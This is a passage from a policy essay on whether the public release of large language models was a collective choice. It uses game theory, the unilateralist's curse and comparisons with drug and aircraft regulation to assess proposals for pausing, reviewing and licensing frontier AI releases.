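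The Senate decided that states could keep making their own rules on AI. This left open whether companies should release language models, which the Senate did not vote on. If it had passed the moratorium on those rules, supporters of free release could have claimed a real collective choice in their favour, at least in the United States.

State legislatures have since used that freedom. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI said that recent incidents in which AI agents hacked real companies should be a warning to everyone (the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026)). Congress may still override the states. A draft bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state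 laws* (2026)). The privacy group EPIC has fought every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

These are collective choices about the rules, and they began after hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots. It is much harder for a legislature to take a product off the market once that many people rely on it.

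### Did everyone sleepwalk into it?

The political theorist Langdon Winner would probably have said that nobody chose the wide release of language models. In *Technologies as Forms of Life* (1983), he wrote that people "willingly sleepwalk through the process of reconstituting the conditions of human existence", a habit he called technological somnambulism.

Winner starts from the claim that a technology can change how people live, as well as having good and bad effects. Chatbots changed schools in this way. A teacher who used to set essays as homework can no longer be sure what they show about a pupil, even if the school never adopted a chatbot. Winner then explains why people rarely debate such changes. Many see technology as a neutral tool and ask only whether someone is using it well. Others think technology develops by its own logic, so people can only adapt.

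According to *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life*, a set of university lecture notes, Winner rejected the idea that technology determines its own course because that idea ignores the real choices people make along the way.

Those choices are also the best objection to describing the release of language models as drift. OpenAI spent nine months deciding how much of GPT-2 to publish, and was still deciding whether to launch ChatGPT the night before its release. Calling the result drift suggests that nobody was responsible, but the people who decided can be named.

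Winner's description fits the public and most governments better, at least up to late 2022. By then, OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 for more than two years, and few legislators had asked what would happen if everybody got something similar. The public and governments then reacted fairly quickly. By the end of March 2023, Italy had acted against ChatGPT and thousands of people had signed a letter calling for a pause.

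Some of the belief in inevitability remains in the argument that a developer may as well release a model because someone else will. OpenAI partly relied on this argument when it published the full GPT-2. But one can predict that a particular competitor will release a similar model next month without holding any theory about technology in general, and that prediction may well be true.

### Was it an experiment on society?

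Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. A new kind of wearable computer is experimental in this sense, unlike a new bridge of a familiar design. Introducing an experimental technology is a social experiment, whether or not anyone calls it that, because some effects will appear only when people use it.

Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what it will do. Once they know, so many people depend on it that change is difficult. Better forecasting helps only up to a point, so he recommends introducing the technology in small steps and learning from each. OpenAI gives much the same reason for iterative deployment.

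But experiments on people have ethical rules. Van de Poel adapts the rules for medical research into 16 conditions for new technologies. The table compares some of these conditions with what developers did.

| Condition | How the wide release of chatbots compares |
|---|---|
| Use other reasonable ways to learn about the risks first | Partly met. Developers test models, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery before its GPT-4o update |
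| Be able and willing to stop or adapt the experiment | Possible for hosted models, impossible for published weights |
| Scale up deliberately, to limit harm and learn more | GPT-2 came out over nine months. ChatGPT had a million users within five days |
| Inform the subjects | Users got warnings. Non-users often don't know a model is involved |
| Get approval from democratically legitimised bodies | Not met for ChatGPT's launch |
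| Let subjects influence the experiment | They have influenced how models behave, but rarely whether to release them |
| Let subjects withdraw | Users can stop. People affected by someone else's use cannot |
| Protect vulnerable people, or make sure they benefit | OpenAI announced parental controls after a family sued over their son's death |
| Make harm reversible, or compensate for it | Some families have settled, but by late October 2026 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury |

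Van de Poel replaces individual consent with approval by a democratic body, and adds rights to influence the experiment and to withdraw from it so that a majority can't sacrifice a minority. Wide release does worst on this group of conditions. OpenAI used the method of an experiment without giving the people in it the usual protections.

A defender of wide release could reply that hardly any consumer technology would meet these conditions. No elected body approved search engines or smartphones before their release, and most people are glad to have them. If the conditions would have delayed such products for years, they may be too strict.

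Van de Poel treats the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, not as a checklist. A developer could therefore argue that the benefits of ChatGPT were large enough to excuse a quick launch. That may be a good argument for the launch, but it doesn't make it a collective choice, because OpenAI weighed the reasons itself. It is also unclear which democratic body should have approved a service that people in many countries could use on the same day.

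### Did democracies choose free release long ago?

The best case for calling wide release a collective choice is that, even without a vote on ChatGPT, OpenAI launched it under a rule that society had chosen and could have changed. In most democracies, people may sell a new product without asking permission, and the law deals with any harm afterwards. Legislatures have made exceptions to this rule by requiring approval for new medicines and aircraft. They made no such exception for software, although voters could have elected people who would.

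Some elected officials still defend the rule. Donald Trump said in his June 2026 order that he did not intend to license AI models. After the Democrats won Congress that November, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argued that the threat of a presidential veto was an opportunity to pass light rules that could address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

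Van de Poel anticipates part of this argument, namely that companies should be free to innovate as long as they don't harm others. He replies that nobody can promise an experimental technology will be harmless, because unknown harm is always possible. He thinks exposing people to unknown harm is acceptable only if there is good reason to expect social benefits. ChatGPT would probably meet that condition, since many people found it useful immediately.

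A bigger problem is that the rule lets companies release products freely but also makes them pay if the products hurt people. Voters who accept free release presumably expect this liability to work. For language models it works badly, because many victims have no realistic way to make the developer pay. Public acceptance of the rule therefore doesn't necessarily mean acceptance of free release without effective liability.

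The rule that companies can sell software without permission is much older than general-purpose models. People who accepted it for word processors had no reason to think about software that could help someone break into a bank. The rule gave OpenAI legal permission to release its models widely and some democratic justification for doing so, but it is weak evidence that the public wanted that release.

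### How competition can produce a result nobody wants

Even the companies may not have wanted the outcome they produced. Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a new model and can either release it now or spend six more months on safety. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for each company, with A's score first.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
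| **A releases now** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by releasing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B waits and 1 instead of nothing if B releases. The same is true for B, so both release and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they could each have had if neither had released.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the AI companies' position in July 2026 as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard example of a collective action problem. If that description is accurate, the fact that every company released its models doesn't show that even the companies, as a group, preferred to release them.

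A fine of more than 1 point for releasing early can solve the problem, because each company would then do better by waiting, whatever the other did. A promise to wait would not be enough, because each company would gain by breaking it.

The answer changes if a company gains less from releasing alone, for example because customers distrust a model released without safety work. If each 4 in the table becomes a 2, a company prefers to wait if the other waits (3 against 2), but still prefers to release if the other releases (1 against 0). Each company will wait if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to wait. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Here companies need only a believable promise to wait, such as one that an outside inspector can verify.

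It is hard to tell which game AI companies are playing. In 2026 several of them said they would slow down if the others did, which is what a company in an assurance game would say. A company in a prisoner's dilemma has a reason to say it too, because it would gain most if its competitors believed it and stopped. OpenAI's short pauses that summer suggest that a company loses less by waiting a week or two alone than the first table implies, but they are little evidence of what it would lose by waiting six months.

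Both tables show only the outcomes for the two companies. Other people may be harmed if both release early, and users lose six months of a useful product if both wait. Two companies that agree to hold back their products may also be breaking competition law, which exists partly to stop such agreements. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

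### The unilateralist's curse

Companies could release too many models even if none of them cared about money, because one company that underestimates the harm can act alone. In 1859, many landowners in Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. Thomas Austin thought a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two, and the rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland. His decision was enough, no matter how many other landowners would have thought it a bad idea.

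Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg tell this story in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) to illustrate a general problem. Several people, all acting for the common good, can each take an action that affects everyone. Each estimates the action's value, with some error. A harmful action goes ahead if even one of them overestimates its value enough to take it, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic person.

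If each of *N* developers has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging a release safe, the chance that at least one of them releases is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If five developers each have an independent 20% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. With one developer it would be 20%, and with ten it would be 89%. The chance of a dangerous release therefore rises as more companies reach the frontier, even if no developer becomes more careless.

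The rule for combining developers' judgements makes a large difference. The table is for five developers, each with a 20% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one and the same chance of mistaking a safe model for a dangerous one.

| Rule | Chance that a dangerous model gets out | Chance that the group blocks a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer can release | 67% | 0.03% |
| A majority must agree | 6% | 6% |
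| All five must agree | 0.03% | 67% |

Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, because one pessimist can block the release of a good model. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse covers this case too, and compare it to the veto in the UN Security Council. In their mathematical model, majority voting does nearly as well as a decision by someone who knows the true value of the action.

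They also consider what a careful person could do without a vote. A developer that finds itself alone in wanting to release should ask why the others disagree, and become more cautious. In one version of their model, a person deciding alone should act whenever they estimate the action's value to be above zero. If any of four people can act alone, each should wait until their estimate exceeds zero by as much as a typical error.

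One group's decision was enough to make a replica of GPT-2 public. A student in Munich kept his replica private, but a group at Brown University published theirs. There was little sign of misuse, so it is unclear whether publishing it was a mistake.

#### Where independence fails

The 67% figure holds only if the five developers make mistakes independently. But they read the same research and hire from one another, and Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. If all five relied on the same evidence and reasoning, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a dangerous release would be 20%. If they made a shared judgement half the time and separate ones the other half, the chance would be about 44%.

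Shared mistakes are less frequent but can be worse. If five developers make the same error, all five release their models, and there is no cautious competitor to show that waiting was possible.

Once one developer has released a model, the next can argue that releasing its own adds little risk, so a single mistake may lead to several releases. Developers also differ in how careful they are. If four each have a 5% chance of error and a fifth has a 50% chance, the chance of a dangerous release is 59%, mostly because of the fifth.

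Bostrom and colleagues add that the people able to act may not be typical, because anyone who thought an action was a bad idea may have stopped developing the ability to do it. People who thought frontier models were too dangerous to build mostly don't run companies that build them, so even a majority vote among developers would lean towards release. Bostrom and colleagues also see a moral case for including the millions of other people who might be affected and might disagree.

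#### Is it really a curse?

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't, but many people are now glad he acted without their agreement. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, makes the general case for people who act alone. Someone who thinks ChatGPT has done far more good than harm could make the same case for OpenAI's decision to release it, since Google had mostly kept its own strongest language models internal.

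Bostrom and colleagues reply to this objection by suggesting that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, and that a wider vote, including the public, might have supported Ellsberg. They also think the curse may have done some good when most scholars were too deferential to authority, but may be more dangerous now that science rewards originality.

The objection is stronger for some releases than for others. The unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo the action, so a company that hosts its model can reasonably act on its own judgement more often than one that publishes the weights. Neither the curse nor the objection is enough to determine whether a particular release was wrong. But if the most optimistic developer determines when a kind of model becomes public, the timing will usually differ from what the developers would have chosen by voting,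 and may differ even more from what everyone else would have chosen.

### Calls for a pause

Since 2023, people have repeatedly tried to turn these separate decisions into a joint one. In March of that year, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The institute argued that unelected technology executives should not make such decisions for everyone.

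The letter was about training, so models already in use would have stayed available. No leading developer stopped. Elon Musk signed it and founded a competing AI company, xAI, the same year. Founder Park's *千人联名叫停 AI 研究？* (2023), a Chinese commentary, said the letter raised a good question but was more like performance art. That is unfair to its effect on public debate, but the signatories had no way to make a company stop.

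Later appeals came from a wider range of people. Unions, churches and campaign groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

Developers then began to ask for something similar. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, but that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead (TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026)). Critics suspected a commercial motive because the company had confidentially filed to sell shares days earlier. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa thought a pause was impossible anyway. He told Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that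 Musk would never slow down.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and Willison later put the number at 1,324. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing down, in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not ask for a halt.

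This request is more modest than the one in 2023, but it may be more useful. A group can't choose between racing and waiting if it has no way to wait. The people who signed were mostly asking for a way to wait. They had no more authority to choose for the public than their employers did, and they asked a government to take part.

On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Their agreement makes it harder to argue that the pace simply reflects what developers want. But Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, warned that the companies' competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. World leaders made similar appeals at the United Nations that month. Anthony Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the leaders'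 appeals on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the situation's urgency required practical solutions.

Outsiders would also need to know how fast the companies are developing AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide up their computing power. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators check such figures from inside the company. Verified figures would help in an assurance game, where each company will wait only if it has good reason to believe that the others are waiting too.

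The most specific plan so far is Jakub Pachocki's proposal for limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes it, each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its models. Because each company would make the promise separately, the plan might avoid some of the antitrust problem. Each company would also be free to drop its promise, but if it wrote the promise into its safety framework, California could enforce it until the company changed the framework.

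## Who should decide, and by what process?

If developers promised one another to slow down, they would still be deciding for everyone else. Other proposals would give some of that power to agencies, private verifiers, courts or groups of governments.

| Proposal | Who sets the acceptable risk? | Who checks? | Who can stop a release, and how fast? | Who can appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-governance with disclosure | The developer | The developer and testers it invites | Its executives, at once | Nobody outside |
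| Mandatory public review | A legislature or agency | The agency | The agency, before release; weeks to years | The developer, usually to a court |
| Licensed private verifiers | Congress in general terms, with verifiers supplying the detail | A verifier the developer pays | The Commerce Secretary, after a warning within 72 hours | The developer |
| Temporary executive power | Officials, within limits set by law | Officials | A minister or president, within days | The developer, to a court |
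| Liability | Courts, after the harm | Claimants and their experts | Usually nobody | Either side |
| International agreement | Governments together | Whoever they agree on | National governments | Depends on the agreement |

### Self-governance with disclosure

Developers know their own models best and can cancel a launch at short notice. If they also have to publish their tests and reasons, outsiders can criticise a bad decision, and no government has to build an expert agency first. But the people judging the risk also gain from the release, and the public often sees their reasons only on launch day.

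In a blueprint for federal law published in June 2026, OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) goes through the blueprint provision by provision. OpenAI's proposal would require CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

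Khan points out that this rule would constrain companies least when CAISI had the most work. She suggests giving an evaluator that runs late a limited extension instead. The blueprint covers only catastrophic risks and would leave privacy, fraud and discrimination to other laws.

### Mandatory review by a public agency

Anthropic proposed a stricter system the same month, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. The government would be able to block or reverse deployments that failed its tests. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, also argues that a model that fails a mandatory review should stay off the market. He compares AI with cars, medicines and nuclear energy.

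#### Medicines

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use. The company must provide evidence from well-controlled trials, which usually take years. The FDA then aims to review most new drugs in about ten months, or six for urgent ones, plus an initial two months for a drug with a new active ingredient. If the review is late, the drug stays off the market, whereas OpenAI's proposed rule would do the opposite.

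OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and two successors by early September. A ten-month review of GPT-5.5 that began on its release would have ended in February 2027.

A bigger problem is that regulators approve a drug for a stated use, while a general-purpose model has many uses. A trial can show whether a drug lowers blood pressure, but no single result can show whether a general-purpose model works. Regulators of medicines face a mild version of this problem, because doctors can prescribe an approved drug for other conditions. But unlike a drug, a model can gain new abilities when someone connects it to the internet.

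#### Aviation

For airliners, regulators set the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failure. Any system failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion per flight hour. The reasoning behind the figure goes roughly like this:

- Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours.
- About a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours.
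- If an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind, each can have a hundredth of that total, or one per billion hours.

The manufacturer has to show that its design meets the standard. Test flights alone can't show this, because even a billion hours would be too few, so engineers combine the failure rates of parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

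Nobody can yet calculate the risk of an AI model the way engineers calculate the risk of an aircraft. Models have no long accident record, no agreed equivalent of a flight hour, and no list of parts with known failure rates. They also face attackers who, unlike bad weather, look for the weakest point and can exploit it repeatedly.

A new airliner typically takes five to nine years to certify, though changes to an existing design can take less time. An agency could likewise review only the changes to an AI model, but it would need its own way of finding out what has changed. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX as a change to an older aircraft. Boeing employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf, and key FAA officials did not know how powerful one automatic control system had become. That system pushed the nose down in two crashes that killed 346 people.

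The division of responsibility can still apply to AI. A public body can decide how often a catastrophe is tolerable even when risk estimates are poor, and it can require a larger safety margin to compensate. A company that sells the product has an interest in a looser limit.

#### Delay and lack of expertise

Slow review can do harm. Sexton cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, after people in Europe and Asia had used it for years. He wants any decision to block a model to have a time limit and be reversible where possible. He also wants staged releases that give defenders of critical infrastructure access first.

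Expertise depends partly on funding. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and recommends at least $100 million a year. Khan thinks the difficulty would be paying enough to attract specialists and building secure computing systems, since running the tests is comparatively cheap. Many suitable people would come from the companies they had to assess, so she recommends rules on conflicts of interest and on moving between those companies and the body that assesses them.

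Money would not immediately produce good tests. Khan notes that there are no agreed ways to measure loss of control or AI self-improvement. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop these measures with AI developers, who would then influence what counts as dangerous. An agency could start with hacking and biology, where tests are better, but it would have to admit that passing them is little evidence that a model is safe in other areas.

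### Licensed private verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create a market for private verifiers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them. Each "very large" developer would have to hire one to judge whether its safety framework and safeguards were adequate. A developer counts as "very large" if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

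The bill defines acceptable risk more clearly than most companies do. It requires that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but it sets no maximum probability, so a sufficiently useful model could carry more risk. This standard is closer to the rule for medicines than to the one for aircraft. Verifiers would propose their own measures and methods, and the Under Secretary would approve them.

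The process would work like this:

1. The verifier reports to the government and the developer at least every six months. It also examines how the developer uses its models internally.
2. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has another seven to say whether that is enough.
3. If the verifier finds that poor safeguards create an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
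4. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, including its development and internal use.

The Secretary could also act without a verifier's warning. But Sexton points out that nobody would have to approve a model before its release. A developer could launch a new model in the months between two reports, as long as it published its own report by launch day.

King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. Fathom, which supports independent verification, argues that competition would lead verifiers to improve their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved poor.

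Verifiers could also compete by being lenient, because developers would choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their products, and those agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Revoking licences and banning conflicts of interest should help, but the bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits after a catastrophe, unless someone could prove wilful misconduct.

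Khan questions whether the similar auditors in OpenAI's blueprint need to be private firms. There are only about five frontier developers, few enough for government staff to assess directly. An agency would also have easier access to classified information. Private verifiers seem more useful if the number of models grows too large for one agency, or if people distrust the government in power.

Large firms can also benefit from rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. The sponsors said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that they tied coverage to very large AI spending so that smaller companies could spend their time on new technology. That protects small companies from the cost, but it also exempts cheap models that are dangerous.

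The bill's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 training operations, the same as California's. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train. The bill would not treat those models as frontier models, although Anthropic would probably count as a frontier developer. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the rules to models below it.

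Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026 with the Democrat Lori Trahan as a co-sponsor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill this Congress has not passed will lapse in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

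The bill would also override state rules on frontier safety reports, audits and incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples. Discussing OpenAI's similar plan, Khan warns that if Congress cancels state laws before the federal system is running, there may be a period with neither.

### A temporary power to restrict models

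The Center for American Progress criticised the suspension of Fable 5 but accepts that a government may need to act before any review is finished. It suggests that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It wants the same checks on restrictions of open-weight models.

The emergency section of the FRONTIER Act shows how such limits could work. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger was too urgent. A final order would need written findings and expire after 90 days, and each renewal would need new findings. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days.

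A developer could request a hearing within ten days of a provisional order and get a decision within another 30. The Secretary would have to justify the order, but could choose the hearing officer. No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The government's controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill an order of similar length could end before any judge considered whether it was justified.

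The bill would still improve on what happened in June. Officials would have to give reasons, and they could not use any other federal power to restrict a frontier model mainly because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A determined administration might avoid that limit by citing a different reason, such as ordinary espionage.

Experience in medicine gives some reassurance that the power to issue AI orders would not be abused. The US health secretary can immediately suspend approval of a drug that is an "imminent hazard", and did so in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes drug, but such suspensions have been extremely rare. But drug regulation has a long public record of evidence, which makes an arbitrary order easier to challenge. A judge who could review an AI order within a week, in private if necessary, would provide some of the same protection.

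A congressional override would probably be a weaker check. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress has generally had to pass a new law to cancel an executive action, and the president can veto that law.

### Liability in place of approval

If liability were the only constraint, a developer would release a model when it chose and pay for any harm afterwards. This avoids delay and gives political bodies no power to block a release. Courts can also consider harms that no agency listed in advance, including those that safety frameworks leave out.

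Khan points out that liability, which OpenAI's blueprint relies on as a backstop, is weakest against catastrophes, because a payment after an epidemic does not undo the epidemic. She adds that OpenAI's phrase "no blanket safe harbors" does not specify what standard of care a court should apply. Congress would have to decide, for example, whether following the safety rules protected a developer from a claim or only counted in its favour.

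Liability and prior review can work together. Airlines pay compensation after a crash, and nobody considers that a reason to stop certifying aircraft.

### Foreign rivals and the Manchester Compact

A country's rules can cover foreign companies that sell there, but they have less effect on a file that people can download from anywhere. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would apply to modified versions of a model and to people who knowingly worked with the developer to evade the order. But it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

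A rule can still help even if rivals eventually escape it. If it delays public access to a dangerous ability by six months, defenders can use that time to repair software, as Anthropic's partners did with Claude Mythos Preview. The benefit shrinks if a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model after two weeks.

Britain wants an international agreement to deal with this. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

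- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third could become a system of disclosure and inspection. None of the four sets a limit on risk or gives anyone the power to stop a release. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish draft standards for discussion, and these may fill some of the gaps. The institute has also told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

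Krasodomski (2026) writes in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by Chatham House, that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Both belong to the G20, but G20 agreements are not legally binding. If a compact had no agreed inspector, each country would have to trust the others' reports and would have a reason to wait and see whether the others complied.

### A part for the people affected

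Companies often say they are "democratising" AI. In a 2023 paper, Elizabeth Seger and her co-authors separated four meanings of the word: letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, sharing its profits more widely, and giving more people influence over how society governs it. They warned against treating wider access as if it covered all four.

A free chatbot lets more people use a model, and published weights also let anyone with the skill adapt it. But when a company decides alone to publish weights, no later vote can reverse the decision, so letting more people develop AI can leave fewer with a say in how it is governed. A representative group can also decide to restrict who may use a model, in which case more people share in the decision but fewer have access.

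#### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, organisers recruit a group that resembles the population, let it hear evidence and question experts, and ask it for recommendations. Ireland convened an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair to consider its constitutional ban on abortion. The members spent five weekends on the subject and recommended change. In May 2018, about 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban.

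An assembly on AI could say how large a medical benefit would justify a 1-in-1,000 chance of an epidemic, or whether a harm such as emotional dependence should be able to delay a release. Experts have no special authority on those questions. The assembly would be poorly placed to judge whether a particular hacking test was sound. It could set general limits every few years for an agency to apply to each model, so it would not have to meet before every launch.

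Britain has tried something similar in health care. For over a decade, NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund, consulted a council of 30 members of the public about value judgements, such as whether to give extra weight to severe illness. Specialists still assessed the evidence on each treatment.

Governments can ignore an assembly's proposals. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate assembly "without filter", but his government later dropped or weakened many of them. A legislature could reduce this risk by promising in advance to vote on the recommendations. Organisers can also steer the result through their choice of experts, so they should publish the list and let critics of all kinds add to it. Neither step would help people in other countries, who would be affected by the same model but have no seats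 in the assembly.

#### Seats on boards, and a right to contest

The FDA's advisory committees usually include a consumer representative among the scientists. The committee only advises, and the other members can easily outvote the representative, but the representative can ask in public why a harm does not count. A review board for AI might give a similar seat to a software maintainer or a nurse. Much of the evidence on weapons would be classified, so without security clearance the representative would not see the most important part of it.

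Most proposals let a developer contest a decision to block its model but give nobody an equal right to contest a decision to release it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the public could report serious safety incidents confidentially. The Under Secretary would have to review reports from developers but could choose whether to review those from the public.

Drug law partly solves this problem by letting anyone petition the FDA to change a decision about a medicine. The agency generally has to respond within 180 days. Drug companies have used such petitions to delay cheaper competitors, so a similar right for AI should require petitioners to show evidence of a specific harm, and the model should stay available while the agency considers the petition, unless the danger is urgent. The agency should also have a much shorter deadline, because after 180 days the developer may have replaced the model.

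### One model under every proposal

Suppose a new model would save 1,200 lives a year through better diagnosis and treatment. It might also help someone carry out a biological attack that killed 100,000 people. The developer, a public agency and an outside panel disagree about how likely that is.

The developer could also give access only to hospitals and laboratories. Suppose this keeps four-fifths of the medical benefit but only a twentieth of the misuse risk. All the figures are invented.

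| | Developer's estimate | Agency's estimate | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an attack, wide release | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50 |
| Expected deaths a year | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Net lives saved, wide release | +1,100 | +700 | −800 |
| Net lives saved, hospitals and laboratories only | +955 | +935 | +860 |

The proposals lead to different decisions:

- **Self-governance:** The developer uses its own estimate, releases the model widely and publishes its reasons.
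- **Public review, weighing benefits against risks:** The agency finds that wide release would do more good than harm, but limited release would do better. It requires limited release if the law lets it attach conditions.
- **Public review with a fixed limit:** Suppose the limit is a 1-in-10,000 chance of such an attack per year. Wide release fails on every estimate. Limited release passes only on the developer's, at 1 in 20,000.
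- **Licensed verifiers:** The developer can launch first. A verifier that agrees with the panel would later call the safeguards inadequate, but it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary only if it also considered the risk imminent.
- **Temporary executive power:** The model goes out unless officials intervene. A suspension gives them time to investigate, but they still need a rule for deciding what to do when it ends.
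- **Liability:** If the developer is worth $100 billion and would lose everything after an attack, its expected loss on its own estimate is $100 million a year. It releases the model widely if it expects to earn more than that.
- **International agreement:** The Manchester Compact gives no answer yet, because it contains no limit. A binding agreement could apply either kind of public review in every country.

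A citizens' assembly could choose between the two kinds of public review. One group might accept the risk of an epidemic to save 1,200 lives a year, while another might refuse that risk whatever the medical benefit, and they couldn't settle the disagreement by calculation.

Comparing expected deaths can show when a delay is worthwhile. A three-month review would lead to 300 deaths by delaying medical benefits. On the agency's estimate, it would also prevent 125 expected deaths from misuse, for a net loss of 175 lives. If the reviewers found a safeguard that halved the misuse risk, the safeguard would save 250 lives a year and make up for that loss in about eight months. On the developer's estimate, it would take five and a half years to make up for the delay. On the panel's estimate, the delay would save lives on balance even if the reviewers found nothing.

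Limited release does well on all three estimates. Even on the developer's estimate, it saves only 145 fewer lives a year than wide release. A process that can only approve or reject wide release would leave out this option, and limited release would no longer be possible if the developer published the weights.
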